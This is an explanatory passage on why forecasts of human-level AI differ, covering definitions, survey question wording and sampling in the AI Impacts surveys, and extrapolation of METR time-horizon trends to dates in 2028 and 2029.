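Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that different definitions explain much of the disagreement between forecasters, but not all of it. An AI system that could do research well enough to replace a company's staff might still be unable to repair a roof, so a forecast of 2027 under one definition can be consistent with a forecast of 2042 under another. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training who worked at the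 same organisation and looked at the same data could still reach very different conclusions.

The way a question is worded can matter as much as its subject. In the December 2024 survey, 56 years separated the date for every task from the date for every occupation. This makes little sense if an occupation is just a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues, who found a gap of nearly 70 years in 2023, could not fully explain it. Respondents had first considered particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or assumed that employers had to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues made this last mistake themselves, describing the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, although its instructions exclude that. (Language models did most of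 the drafting of their report, which human researchers then checked.)

Forecasts of the same event can depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents estimated when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI after a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Grace and colleagues average the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

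Survey forecasts also depend on who answers and when. About 10% of the people invited to the latest AI Impacts survey replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals that AI Impacts uses to find people. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and co-authors found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but that comparison leaves out people who were never invited. The latest answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so the respondents hadn't seen the reasoning models of 2025 or the agents of 2026. Given how much opinion changed between 2022 and 2023, the 2042 forecast is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

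The recent and long-run trends give dates only about 16 months apart for when AI will reach a time horizon of one working year. In September 2026 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings away. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach that horizon around May 2028. At the average rate for 2019 to 2025, one doubling about every 6.5 months, it would take until about September 2029. A forecaster who expects human-level AI in the 2040s must therefore believe that growth will slow well below its long-run rate, or that an AI able to finish a year-long software project could still be decades away from doing other work as well as people.
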